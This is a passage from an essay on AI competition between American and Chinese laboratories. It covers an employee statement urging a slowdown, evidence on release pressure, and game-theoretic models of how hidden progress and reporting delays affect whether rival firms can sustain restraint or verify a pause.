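Many employees of leading AI companies wanted to slow down. In July, they began signing *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that called on the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. It had 1,134 signatures by 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) and later passed 1,300, according to the Institute for Progress. The signatures show that news of a close rival does not make everyone in a laboratory want to go faster, though the timing does not show that Kimi K3 prompted the statement.

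There is moderate evidence that Chinese releases changed American companies' prices and release dates, but very little that they made companies less careful. Stronger evidence would have to come from inside the companies, such as records showing that a laboratory had planned six weeks of safety tests and cut them to three after a rival's release.

### Visibility as reassurance

The case for openness is that countries may overestimate a rival whose capabilities they cannot see. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have averted the missile race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. Similarly, an American government that can test the best Chinese models has less reason to plan for an imaginary one that is far better.

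Knowing each other's level could also help rivals agree to slow down. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic argues that a meaningful pause would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse how hidden progress affects such restraint. Two firms can develop AI at any speed up to 1, while safety research advances at a slower, fixed speed, g. Disaster becomes possible once the leading model gets ahead of safety research. The firms can stay safe if both move at speed g, but each would earn more by pulling ahead of the other. The economists think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

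If each firm's progress stays hidden for a time L before release, a firm that breaks the arrangement can build up a lead of

L × (1 − g)

before its rival notices. Suppose g is 0.5 and firms hold their models for 3.5 months, as Anthropic did with the first Mythos-class models. The cheat gains a lead worth 1.75 months of full-speed work. With a holding time of one month, it gains only half a month.

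When the risk of disaster is moderate, the firms can sustain restraint only if L is short enough. If the risk is low, they race even when they can see each other's progress quickly, and if it is high enough, they can sustain restraint however long L is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to report on models before release. A rival can learn much the same thing from an open release, but only after the holding time has passed.

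A release is even less useful for showing that a laboratory has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that can permanently stop development but learn of each other's decision only after a delay. If the delay is too long, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops cannot expect the other to respond in time. Shortening the delay somewhat can backfire when firms only partly trust each other, because each is tempted to wait until the other has stopped. A very short delay makes an early stop possible again.

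Moonshot releases a major model about every six months. If it stopped development the day after a release, a rival watching only for new models would see nothing unusual for about half a year.
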